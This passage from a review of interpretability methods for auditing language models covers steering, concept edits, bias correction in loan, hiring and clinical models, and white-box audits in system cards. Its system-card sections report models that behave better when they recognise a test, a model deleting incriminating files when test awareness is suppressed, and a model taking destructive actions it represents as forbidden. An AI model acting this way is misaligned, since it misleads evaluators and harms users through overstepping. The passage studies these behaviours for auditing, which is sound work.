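Agents also fail to use black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described how one model grew more enthusiastic over a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, which is plausible given how small their auditor was. Stronger auditors have since taken a different test, and internal readings didn't help them either.

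### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had implanted. Their method, CHIVE, starts with prompts taken mostly from users' real conversations with chatbots. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs in new answers to each version. Finally, a language model judges whether the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.

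In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with this function:

$$\texttt{randomNum(max, min)} = \lfloor \text{random} \times \texttt{max} \rfloor + \texttt{min}.$$

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With the inputs 10 and 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that the results run from 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the error, so Gemma seems to have relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

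Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The false claims are not easy to spot, because the agent had thought those edits were worth trying. A predictor then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one internal tool up to five times.

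The table shows how well three predictors separated true from false claims about Gemma, measured by AUC.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls did not help, and neither did an overnight search in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the instructions and settings for each tool.

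The tools did influence the predictors' answers. When Opus 4.8 used the natural-language autoencoder, which describes hidden states in free text, it changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

Some of the changes were well founded. Gemma had wrongly described a piece of reconstructed code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The free-text descriptions repeated that idea at every token of Gemma's explanation and never mentioned code reconstruction. The predictor correctly inferred from this that Gemma had memorised the association and wasn't relying on the surrounding text.

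In another conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

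### Readings of presence and readings of use

Karvonen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the free-text descriptions. They took 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour and had a language model search the descriptions for an explicit statement that the edited feature caused it. It found one for only 3 claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the conversation, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

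Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the prediction made from the conversation alone raised its AUC by only 0.001. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but, like probes, didn't show whether one caused the other, so the predictor still had to guess.

Zhong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models whose decision rules they knew. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten fields. Each model's rule used one to four of these fields. A third of the models learned to state their real reasons, a third learned to cite unrelated fields, and a third had no training in giving reasons. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the agent's accuracy in per cent.

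| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | No reasons trained | Accurate reasons | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Relevance scores for each field (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Asking the model for its reasons helped auditors most when those reasons were accurate, but made them do worse than they would have without it when the reasons were misleading. RelP's relevance scores helped in every case. RelP is related to the derivative in TCAV and estimates how much each field contributes to the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. An auditor who can't tell whether a model's reasons are accurate is better off using RelP, although the gain is modest.

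To find out what each tool was measuring, Zhong and colleagues analysed how its scores varied between fields. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the sparse autoencoder methods, the figure was about 2% or less. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which field it was. In the bank's case, such a tool would show "debt" for any profile that lists debts, whether or not the model uses them.

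These are artificial rules in a very small model, so the exact gains may not carry over. But the pattern fits the CHIVE results well and suggests that the bank should prefer tools that estimate a concept's effect on the rating over tools that list the concepts present. Contributions in a concept bottleneck estimate an effect, but only at the last step, and none of these studies tested whether such contributions help an auditor.

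### Do concept explanations help a person predict a model?

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a reader can predict a classifier's answers after seeing an explanation of it. One of the classifiers sorts biographies by occupation. The reader first learns which concepts matter for each class, for example "surgery" for surgeons, and in some versions also studies a few classified texts. The reader then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, which come without explanations because a list of important concepts could give the answer away.

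The readers were language models, mainly GPT-4o-mini, standing in for people. This let Poché and colleagues run 24,560 variations for about seven dollars. They acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank the explanation methods in the same order.

The best method was non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each hidden state by only adding concepts together. Its explanations beat having no explanation in 65% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Sparse autoencoders did so in 57%, though the study used an older design that probably understates what they can do. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, was slightly worse than no explanation, at 47%.

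The explanations made no detectable difference when GPT-4o-mini was given the class names, probably because it could recognise a surgeon's biography without using the concepts. They clearly helped only after Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0".

This matters for an audit because the bank's auditor does know that the classes are "Good" and "Bad", and can already guess most ratings from income and debt. An explanation is useful to the auditor where the model's ratings differ from what a sensible person would expect. An average over all applicants could easily hide whether the explanation helps in those cases, so a study with real auditors should score them separately.

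Readers also did better with the five words that most strongly activate a concept than with labels from OpenAI's o1 model. A bank could therefore show its auditors those words alongside any label.

### Implanted and natural behaviour

AuditBench may overstate how well internal tools work, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces. A model trained to conceal a word may represent that word even when the conversation doesn't refer to it, so the auditor only has to notice the unrelated concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where it doesn't stand out.

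Szablewski and colleagues used different training methods to give 61 small models harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, the training method greatly affected how easily activation oracles, steering and two other internal methods revealed the habit. Habits were often harder to read when the training data formed part of the model's normal training, and usually much harder when a model had learned by copying another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders produced so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

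Among studies that implant a behaviour, *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) is the closest to the bank's problem. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to treat young patients more aggressively, or to give Asian patients lower doses. For each of 163 models, an agent saw ten biased answers and could then question the model and use one of three internal tools.

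The agent identified the race bias most often and the age bias least often. All three internal tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias. When the agent used questioning alone, it tended to do better the more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79). The loan models that Arcuschin and colleagues studied mostly left gender out of their reasoning, so questioning would probably work less well on them, but that doesn't mean internal tools would work better.

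### Suggesting what to test

Supporters of internal tools often argue that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which the auditor then checks in other ways. CHIVE does not test this claim, because the predictor receives the hypothesis ready-made.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that a good language model can usually guess the hypothesis anyway. They took four cases where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the cause at least 60% of the time.

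This argument is good when someone has already noticed the behaviour, but weaker when nobody has. Four published cases are also a small sample. Karvonen and colleagues accept that readings could help to flag unusual behaviour in large collections of transcripts or to suggest what a specially trained model is hiding. Readings helped in this way in the AI regulation case in AuditBench, although varied prompts worked better.

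Another objection is that CHIVE allowed the predictor only to read hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid edits to the prompt, because running the edit would reveal the answer, and they excluded steering because it nearly does the same. Their result therefore isn't evidence against the steering test in the credit audit. It also leaves open whether better tools could recover causes from the same hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats making internal tools useful to auditing agents as an unsolved problem.

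If the auditor can make the relevant edit, there is little reason to predict its effect from a reading, because a full CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars in model fees. Readings would be most valuable when no clean edit exists, for example when the auditor wants to know whether a model treated applicants fairly because it recognised the audit. But then nothing else can confirm the reading, and these tools failed on questions with known answers, which is a reason to give it little weight.

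## Can predictions be corrected by editing concepts?

Suppose the bank has changed men to women in its loan profiles, seen more "Bad" ratings, and wants to correct the model without retraining it. It could edit the concept of gender inside the model. This can work even if gender readings explain individual ratings poorly, because the edit is judged by how it changes the ratings. But the bank could also add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore gender. That takes almost no effort, so an edit is worth making only if it corrects the ratings better than the prompt does.

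### Adding, removing and subtracting

To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's direction to the hidden state. They scale the direction to length one, written *e*<sub>c</sub>, and add it at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\, e_c.$$

The same strength *γ* moves the logits more for some concepts than for others. They therefore set it from the largest effect that one unit of the direction has on any token:

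$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\,(e_c \cdot W_y)}.$$

With a target *τ* of 5, a direction that raises a logit by at most 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 10, and one that raises it by at most 0.25 gets a strength of 20. A negative strength pushes the text away from the concept.

Adding the same amount to every hidden state does little about unequal treatment because it moves men and women together. To close the gap, the edit has to depend on each applicant's reading. Karvonen and Marks's midpoint edit does this by moving every reading to the same value. They also tried setting the reading to zero, which worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero can lie far outside the normal range. If women average 44 along the direction and men average 40, the midpoint edit moves each average by 2, while setting the reading to zero moves them by 44 and 40.

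A developer can also subtract a concept from the logits directly. The alignment of the concept with token *v* is *a*<sub>v</sub> = *W*<sub>v</sub> · *e*<sub>c</sub>, and plain subtraction at strength *s* gives

$$\ell_v \rightarrow \ell_v - s\,a_v.$$

This lowers the logits of tokens that fit the concept. But some tokens have a negative alignment, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their gated version leaves such tokens alone:

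$$\ell_v \rightarrow \ell_v - s\,\max(0, a_v).$$

With invented alignments and a strength of 4, the changes would be:

| Token | Alignment | Plain subtraction | Gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "journal" | +0.8 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| "window" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "breakpoints" | −0.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 |

Plain subtraction makes "breakpoints" about seven times as likely relative to "window". Madsen and colleagues combine the gated version with a negative push on the hidden state.

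Gated subtraction is suited to keeping a subject out of generated text, but it doesn't suit the bank's problem because it takes the same amount off the "Bad" logit for every applicant. In the earlier example, the "Bad" logit was 0.40 above the "Good" logit for a woman and 0.02 below it for a matching man. Subtracting 0.5 from "Bad" would give both a "Good" rating, but it would leave the 0.42 difference between them and make the bank more lenient towards everyone.

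*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an edit to Steerling that does depend on the reading, because it removes a concept's contribution inside the bottleneck. For the bank, this edit would remove only what passes through the variable labelled "gender". That was 0.02 of the difference in the example, so 0.40 would remain.

### How well Steerling responds to steering

Nguyen steered Steerling towards each of 100 concepts as it continued 20 neutral prompts, and a language model scored the continuations. Steering raised the average score for expressing the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the text quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not compare steering with prompting.

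Madsen and colleagues later made that comparison with 72 randomly chosen concepts. The prompting condition put the concept's label and description in front of the text. A judge scored concept and quality from 0 to 2, and they combined the two averages with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{2}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{quality}}.$$

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Overall |
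|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but prompting scored better overall. Most of the quality gap arose because prompting improved the text, perhaps by giving the model something definite to write about. Steering made the text only slightly worse than it was without intervention.

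A more serious problem was that readings for about a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, stayed near zero no matter how strongly Madsen and colleagues edited the concepts. They attribute this to the model's training, which did not include added directions.

Madsen and colleagues therefore included four short phases in mid-training to train the model to respond to steering. In these phases, they added a concept's direction at positions where the text expressed that concept. One loss rewarded a high reading for the concept, and another rewarded words typical of it. In a comparison, the overall steering score was 1.088 without these phases and 1.189 with them. The gain came mostly from better text, and scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

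The final model scores 1.148, almost the same as the 1.156 for prompting, but the prompting score comes from the model before mid-training. Mid-training improved the model in general, so prompting would probably score higher now too. Madsen and colleagues don't report a new score for it.

The overall score can also overstate how well steering works, because it is calculated from the average concept and quality scores. If one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is the overall score, even though neither text is useful. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the score for each text before averaging, the score for steering after mid-training fell from 1.148 to 0.963.

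### Harmful requests

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tests concept edits on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. One method suppresses the concepts that were active during a harmful answer. Another takes the pattern of concept readings from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes it on the model's response to a harmful prompt. The share of harmful responses fell from 80% to 29%.

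According to the company, this exceeds the effect of fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. But the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA-8B, which may have started with a different rate of harmful responses and may respond differently to fine-tuning. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning Steerling on the same examples and testing the edited and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts.

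The post gives no sample size, though the fall is too large to be chance in any reasonable sample. Even with 100 prompts, the margin of error on 29% would be about nine points. The post also gives no results for harmless prompts, which matters more because a model that refused every request would have a rate of 0% and be useless. Copying the refusal pattern also requires something to identify the prompt as harmful first, and a program that can do that could return the refusal without running the model.

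### Why prompting is hard to beat

Steerling's results fit a wider pattern. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small Gemma 2 models. They measured how strongly each method made the models express up to 500 concepts and what else it changed, such as fluency, relevance to the request, knowledge, mathematics and social bias. Among the methods that edit hidden states, those that produced stronger expression of concepts than prompting also caused more side effects. One of the stronger methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale with a maximum of 2, but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Stronger edits generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

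Yang and colleagues also took methods built on English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept often still appeared, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the request. If a bank tested an edit on new kinds of application and checked only whether it still had its intended effect, the bank would miss this sort of damage.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer a possible explanation for the strength of prompting. They subtracted a model's hidden states without a steering prompt from its hidden states with one, token by token. The prompt changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Their own method calculates a separate strength for each token from its hidden state:

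$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z.$$

*z* is the concept direction, *α* sets the overall strength, and training fits *w* and *b* so that the edit imitates a successful prompt. In their tests, the method compared well with prompting on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards named concepts, and on steering towards personality traits. The method that gained 1.30 points in Yang and colleagues' comparison is a version of this one, so the method's advantage shrinks when the evaluation counts more kinds of damage.

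Prompting also has less of an advantage on some targets. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that prompting remains best on AxBench, but a new steering method beats it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models studied. A topic is easy to request in words, but the bank wants gender to make no difference, and none of these benchmarks measures that.

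Poor technical choices can make steering look worse than it is. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, built directions by comparing prompts with and without an instruction to adopt a certain fear, mood or persona. They tested hidden states from each of four tokens at the end of the prompt that only mark the start of the model's reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded for 74.5% of fears with one of these tokens and for 9% to 12% with the other three. For moods, the token that worked best for fears did worst, at 72.5%, while another reached 99%.

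Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore choose the token separately for each layer, using the one that draws most heavily on the instruction. They also steer only the layers where tokens draw on the instruction more than expected by chance. These two choices, together with a change in how they fit the direction, made about 95% of 512 concepts steerable, compared with fewer than half for earlier methods.

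A failed edit may therefore mean only that someone used the wrong token or layer. Yang and colleagues applied all their single-layer edits at layer 20, so other layers might have narrowed the gap with prompting. Conversely, if the bank tries fifty combinations of token and layer and reports the best, some of its success will be luck. It should choose the settings on one set of profiles and test them on another.

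### Correcting hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence that an edit can correct a model's decisions better than a prompt can. They instructed all their models not to discriminate, using four versions of the instruction that ranged from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness. With a real company's description in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B still favoured Black candidates by 11 percentage points. They then applied the midpoint edit for race and gender at every token and in every layer. The remaining differences in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and never above 2.5.

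The correction also worked on inputs unlike the short synthetic scenarios used to find the directions. The tests used real résumés and text from companies' careers pages, and the edit reduced bias even when a college's alumni network was the only clue to a candidate's race. Edits don't always generalise this way. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, whose edit roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but generalised poorly to prompts with a different format.

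The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompts.

| Model | Change in MMLU (points) | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

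Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that probably doesn't explain all of the change in Gemma-3 12B. If race and gender each caused a gap of 12 points, the largest average gap in the study, and the edit gave all four groups a rate between the old extremes, the overall rate could change by at most 12 points. It rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made the model more lenient in general, and an employer using the edited model would interview a quarter more candidates.

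Acceptance changed by no more than 1.8 points when the prompts were simple and the models showed little bias to begin with. An employer who tested the edit only on such prompts would have missed the larger shift.

Neither MMLU nor the acceptance rate shows whether the edited model still prefers better-qualified candidates. The employer could find out by adding a relevant qualification to some résumés and checking whether it helps as much with the edit as without it.

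### Correcting clinical predictions

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had much less success on realistic medical tasks. In two Gemma 2 models, they looked for sparse autoencoder features that predict from a hospital patient's notes whether the patient is Black. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. The most predictive feature responded to "African-American", but also to cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening this feature raised the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

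Deleting this feature worked well on a simple task where the model invented a patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | No correction | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share of Black patients as better, which is reasonable when the model starts at 99%. But a strong enough edit could make Black patients too rare, so a hospital would need a target, such as their share among real patients.

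The realistic tasks were to judge from a patient's notes whether they were at risk of a condition, or to decide whether a patient should receive pain medication. The models' answers changed depending on whether the text described the same patient as Black or white. Ahsan and Wallace deleted every feature with a race-related label, seven in one model and nine in the other. This made no difference to the racial gap in three of five tests. In the other two, the gap was measured as the average difference in the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit between the Black and white versions of each patient. It was 0.51 for uterine fibroids and 0.18 for gestational hypertension, and deleting the features reduced it by only 0.05 and 0.03. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests. For cocaine abuse, this instruction overcorrected, making "yes" more likely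 for white patients than for Black patients.

Strengthening the feature thus had a large effect, but deleting it had almost none. The models could respond to the feature, but most of the racial difference in their ordinary answers must have had other causes. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be spread more widely in realistic notes and mixed with medical concepts, in which case removing it could also remove information a doctor needs.

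The hiring edit may have worked better because it changed a whole direction in every layer, while the clinical edit deleted a few features in one layer. But deleting features in five layers at once did not help. Running the midpoint edit on the clinical notes would show whether the method or the task explains the difference in results.

A developer can also edit concepts during training, so that the model learns to predict without them. Mu and Chen (2026) did this in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* for models that use discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. These notes contain templates, separators and other artefacts that may predict deaths at one hospital for reasons unrelated to patients' health. A language model labelled each sparse autoencoder feature three times, and Mu and Chen removed a feature only if it was labelled an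 artefact of formatting or anonymisation all three times. They subtracted these features from the hidden state, then trained only the later layers, which received the edited states.

The table compares the resulting AUC with the AUC from plain fine-tuning and from deleting artefacts from the text. All four rows use the same type of autoencoder.

| Model and layer | Plain fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | Artefact features subtracted |
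|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |

Subtracting features beat plain fine-tuning in three of the four rows, but the gains were small, and in one row deleting the artefacts from the text did almost as well. Prompting is competitive here too. GPT-4, a 2023 model, reached an F1 score of 0.324 without any training on these notes. F1 combines the share of predicted deaths that were correct with the share of actual deaths that the model predicted. In the main comparison, Mu and Chen's models scored between 0.204 and 0.323 at the standard decision threshold, and the best reached 0.341 with a tuned threshold.

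Mu and Chen checked that the choice of features mattered. Blocking artefact features improved predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. Mu and Chen removed artefacts to make predictions hold up elsewhere, but the evidence for this is weaker because all the notes came from one institution. They also warn that artefact features may carry valid clinical information or vary with patients' demographics, and they recommend expert review and reporting results separately for patient groups. Any artefacts the autoencoder missed stay in the hidden state after the subtraction, so the later layers could still learn to use them.

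### Testing a correction at the bank

The bank should run the edit and the prompt on the same new profiles, including signs of gender that played no part in building the direction. In percentage points, the results might look like this:

| Correction | Extra "Bad" ratings for women over matching men | All "Bad" ratings | Rise in "Bad" ratings when stated debt doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 30 | 20 |
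| Prompt | 3 | 31 | 19 |
| Edit | 1 | 38 | 9 |

The edit leaves the smallest gap between women and men, but it also halves the model's response to debt and gives many more applicants a bad rating. The prompt would be the better correction unless the bank requires a gap of less than three points. If the bank has records of who repaid, it should also check which version predicts repayment better for women and for men separately.

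The gender reading can't show whether the midpoint edit stopped the model from using gender. The edit gives every applicant the same reading, and that would be true even if the model went on to infer gender from a career break. Training a model to produce a particular reading can also make that reading unreliable. Steerling's practice phases rewarded a high reading wherever a concept's direction was added, so a high reading after steering is poor evidence that the text expresses the concept.

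The bank could also combine the two corrections. Karvonen and Marks applied their edit on top of instructions not to discriminate, and the bank could try its prompt with a gentler edit that moves each gender reading only halfway to the midpoint. That might keep more of the response to debt, and the bank could check this by running the same profiles again.

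## Who can run such audits on leading models, and what have they reported?

A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can carry out every test described so far. If it sends its loan profiles to a closed model, it gets back only answers and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The strongest models are closed, so concept-level audits of them come from their developers and the few outsiders the developers give access to.

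### What each measurement needs

| Measurement | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers after a change in the text | Outputs |
| Comparing scores after a change in the text | Probabilities of the permitted answers |
| Probes, directions, sparse autoencoders, free-text descriptions | Hidden states |
| Steering, removing or swapping a concept | The ability to change hidden states while the model runs |
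| TCAV and other derivatives | Gradients, which someone has to compute from the weights |
| Contributions in a concept bottleneck | Concept readings, concept directions and output weights |
| A baseline from a randomised copy | The model's design and enough computing power to run a copy |
| Finding out when or why a model learned a concept | Training data and checkpoints (versions saved during training) |

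Seeing probabilities instead of answers can save an auditor a great deal of work. Suppose a model rates about 40% of applicants "Bad", and the bank wants to measure the gap between women and men to within one percentage point. If the auditor sees only answers, which the model picks at random according to its probabilities, the number of answers needed for each gender is about

$$n = 2p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2 = 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 18{,}400.$$

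An auditor who sees the probability of "Bad" for each profile avoids this sampling noise and can often manage with far fewer profiles.

An auditor can work with a model's hidden states without having a copy of its weights. The developer can run the auditor's code on its own machines and send back the readings, which keeps the weights secure. The auditor then has to trust that the developer used the right model.

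Auditing an open model is not a substitute for auditing a closed one, because results can differ even between closely related models. In the credit audit, stating the applicant's gender had opposite effects on Llama-3.1-8B and on a finance model from the Llama family. A gender slope from Llama is therefore not evidence about a closed model, though it can suggest which wordings to try on one.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

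A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a leading model before release. The audit focused on test awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. During training, the model increasingly said that a scenario looked like a test. Models rarely misbehave when they say this, so the tests could be making the model look safer than it is.

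Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early checkpoint with the final model. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several features related to fake or fictional material were among those whose activation had increased most. Their labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

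They then chose 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from subtracting the hidden states for pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They suppressed one direction at a time by steering away from it at every token.

The unedited model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of 100 tempting scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 5% of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8 to 9%. In one case, it deleted incriminating files. The older Claude Sonnet 4, also unedited, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios.

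As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the ten suspected ones. These edits produced no misconduct and reduced talk of tests less than suppressing the suspected features did. The equal length makes this a better control than the mortgage audit's, where the control directions were much shorter.

How convincing the control is depends on how many of the suspected features had an effect. If only one of the 20 features had caused misconduct, it would have been a suspected one half the time by luck. If five had, the probability that all five were suspected ones would be

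$$\binom{10}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5} = \frac{252}{15{,}504} \approx 1.6\%.$$

An auditor should therefore report the results for every direction, not just the largest result. The random features are a less exact control for the four directions built from sentence pairs, because those directions had different lengths.

Testing random features does not rule out every other explanation. A direction might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, so suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the sentence pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct, but says it cannot rule it out. The edit may also have damaged the model's reasoning. The edited model deleted the files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual when the unedited model misbehaves. The researchers tuned the strength of the edits to make effects visible without garbling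 the text, so 8 to 9% is not an estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression led to misconduct in one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, there was no misconduct with or without suppression. The early checkpoint was much more sensitive, and on the tempting scenarios it sometimes misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. This is another reason to be careful about transferring results, since they differed even between two checkpoints of one model on which the autoencoder worked about equally well.

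Anthropic also studied the model's behaviour without any edits. It collected 1,000 answers from the early checkpoint and checked whether four of the features could predict which answers were misconduct. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. The steering result is good evidence that the model's behaviour can depend on these directions, but the directions explain little of why it behaved well in one answer and badly in another.

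### Internal readings in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has continued to report internal readings. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the *Claude Mythos Preview* card, the card describes a sparse autoencoder about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to find the features that mattered most to an output, and the labels included "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Gradients are a step towards measuring how much an output depends on a feature, though in Pando's small models, features ranked this way did not help an agent predict decisions.

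Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. On its own, such a measurement shows that the model represents the action as forbidden, which it might also do while reading about someone else's crime. A researcher could strengthen this representation and count the destructive actions again to test whether it restrains the model.

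In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that test awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

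The post's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. This matters because 43% is compatible with a large effect or none. Suppose suppressing test awareness would raise misconduct by 5 percentage points in those transcripts and change nothing in the others. The overall rate would then rise by

$$0.43 \times 5 \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

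If awareness only made the model more polite, the rise would be zero. The judge's view that a reading "connects" to a choice cannot establish whether this is the case, because readings in the CHIVE experiments often mentioned both a feature and a behaviour without showing that one caused the other. Counting bad actions with and without suppression, as in the 2025 card, would be much more informative.

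### What outside assessors can see

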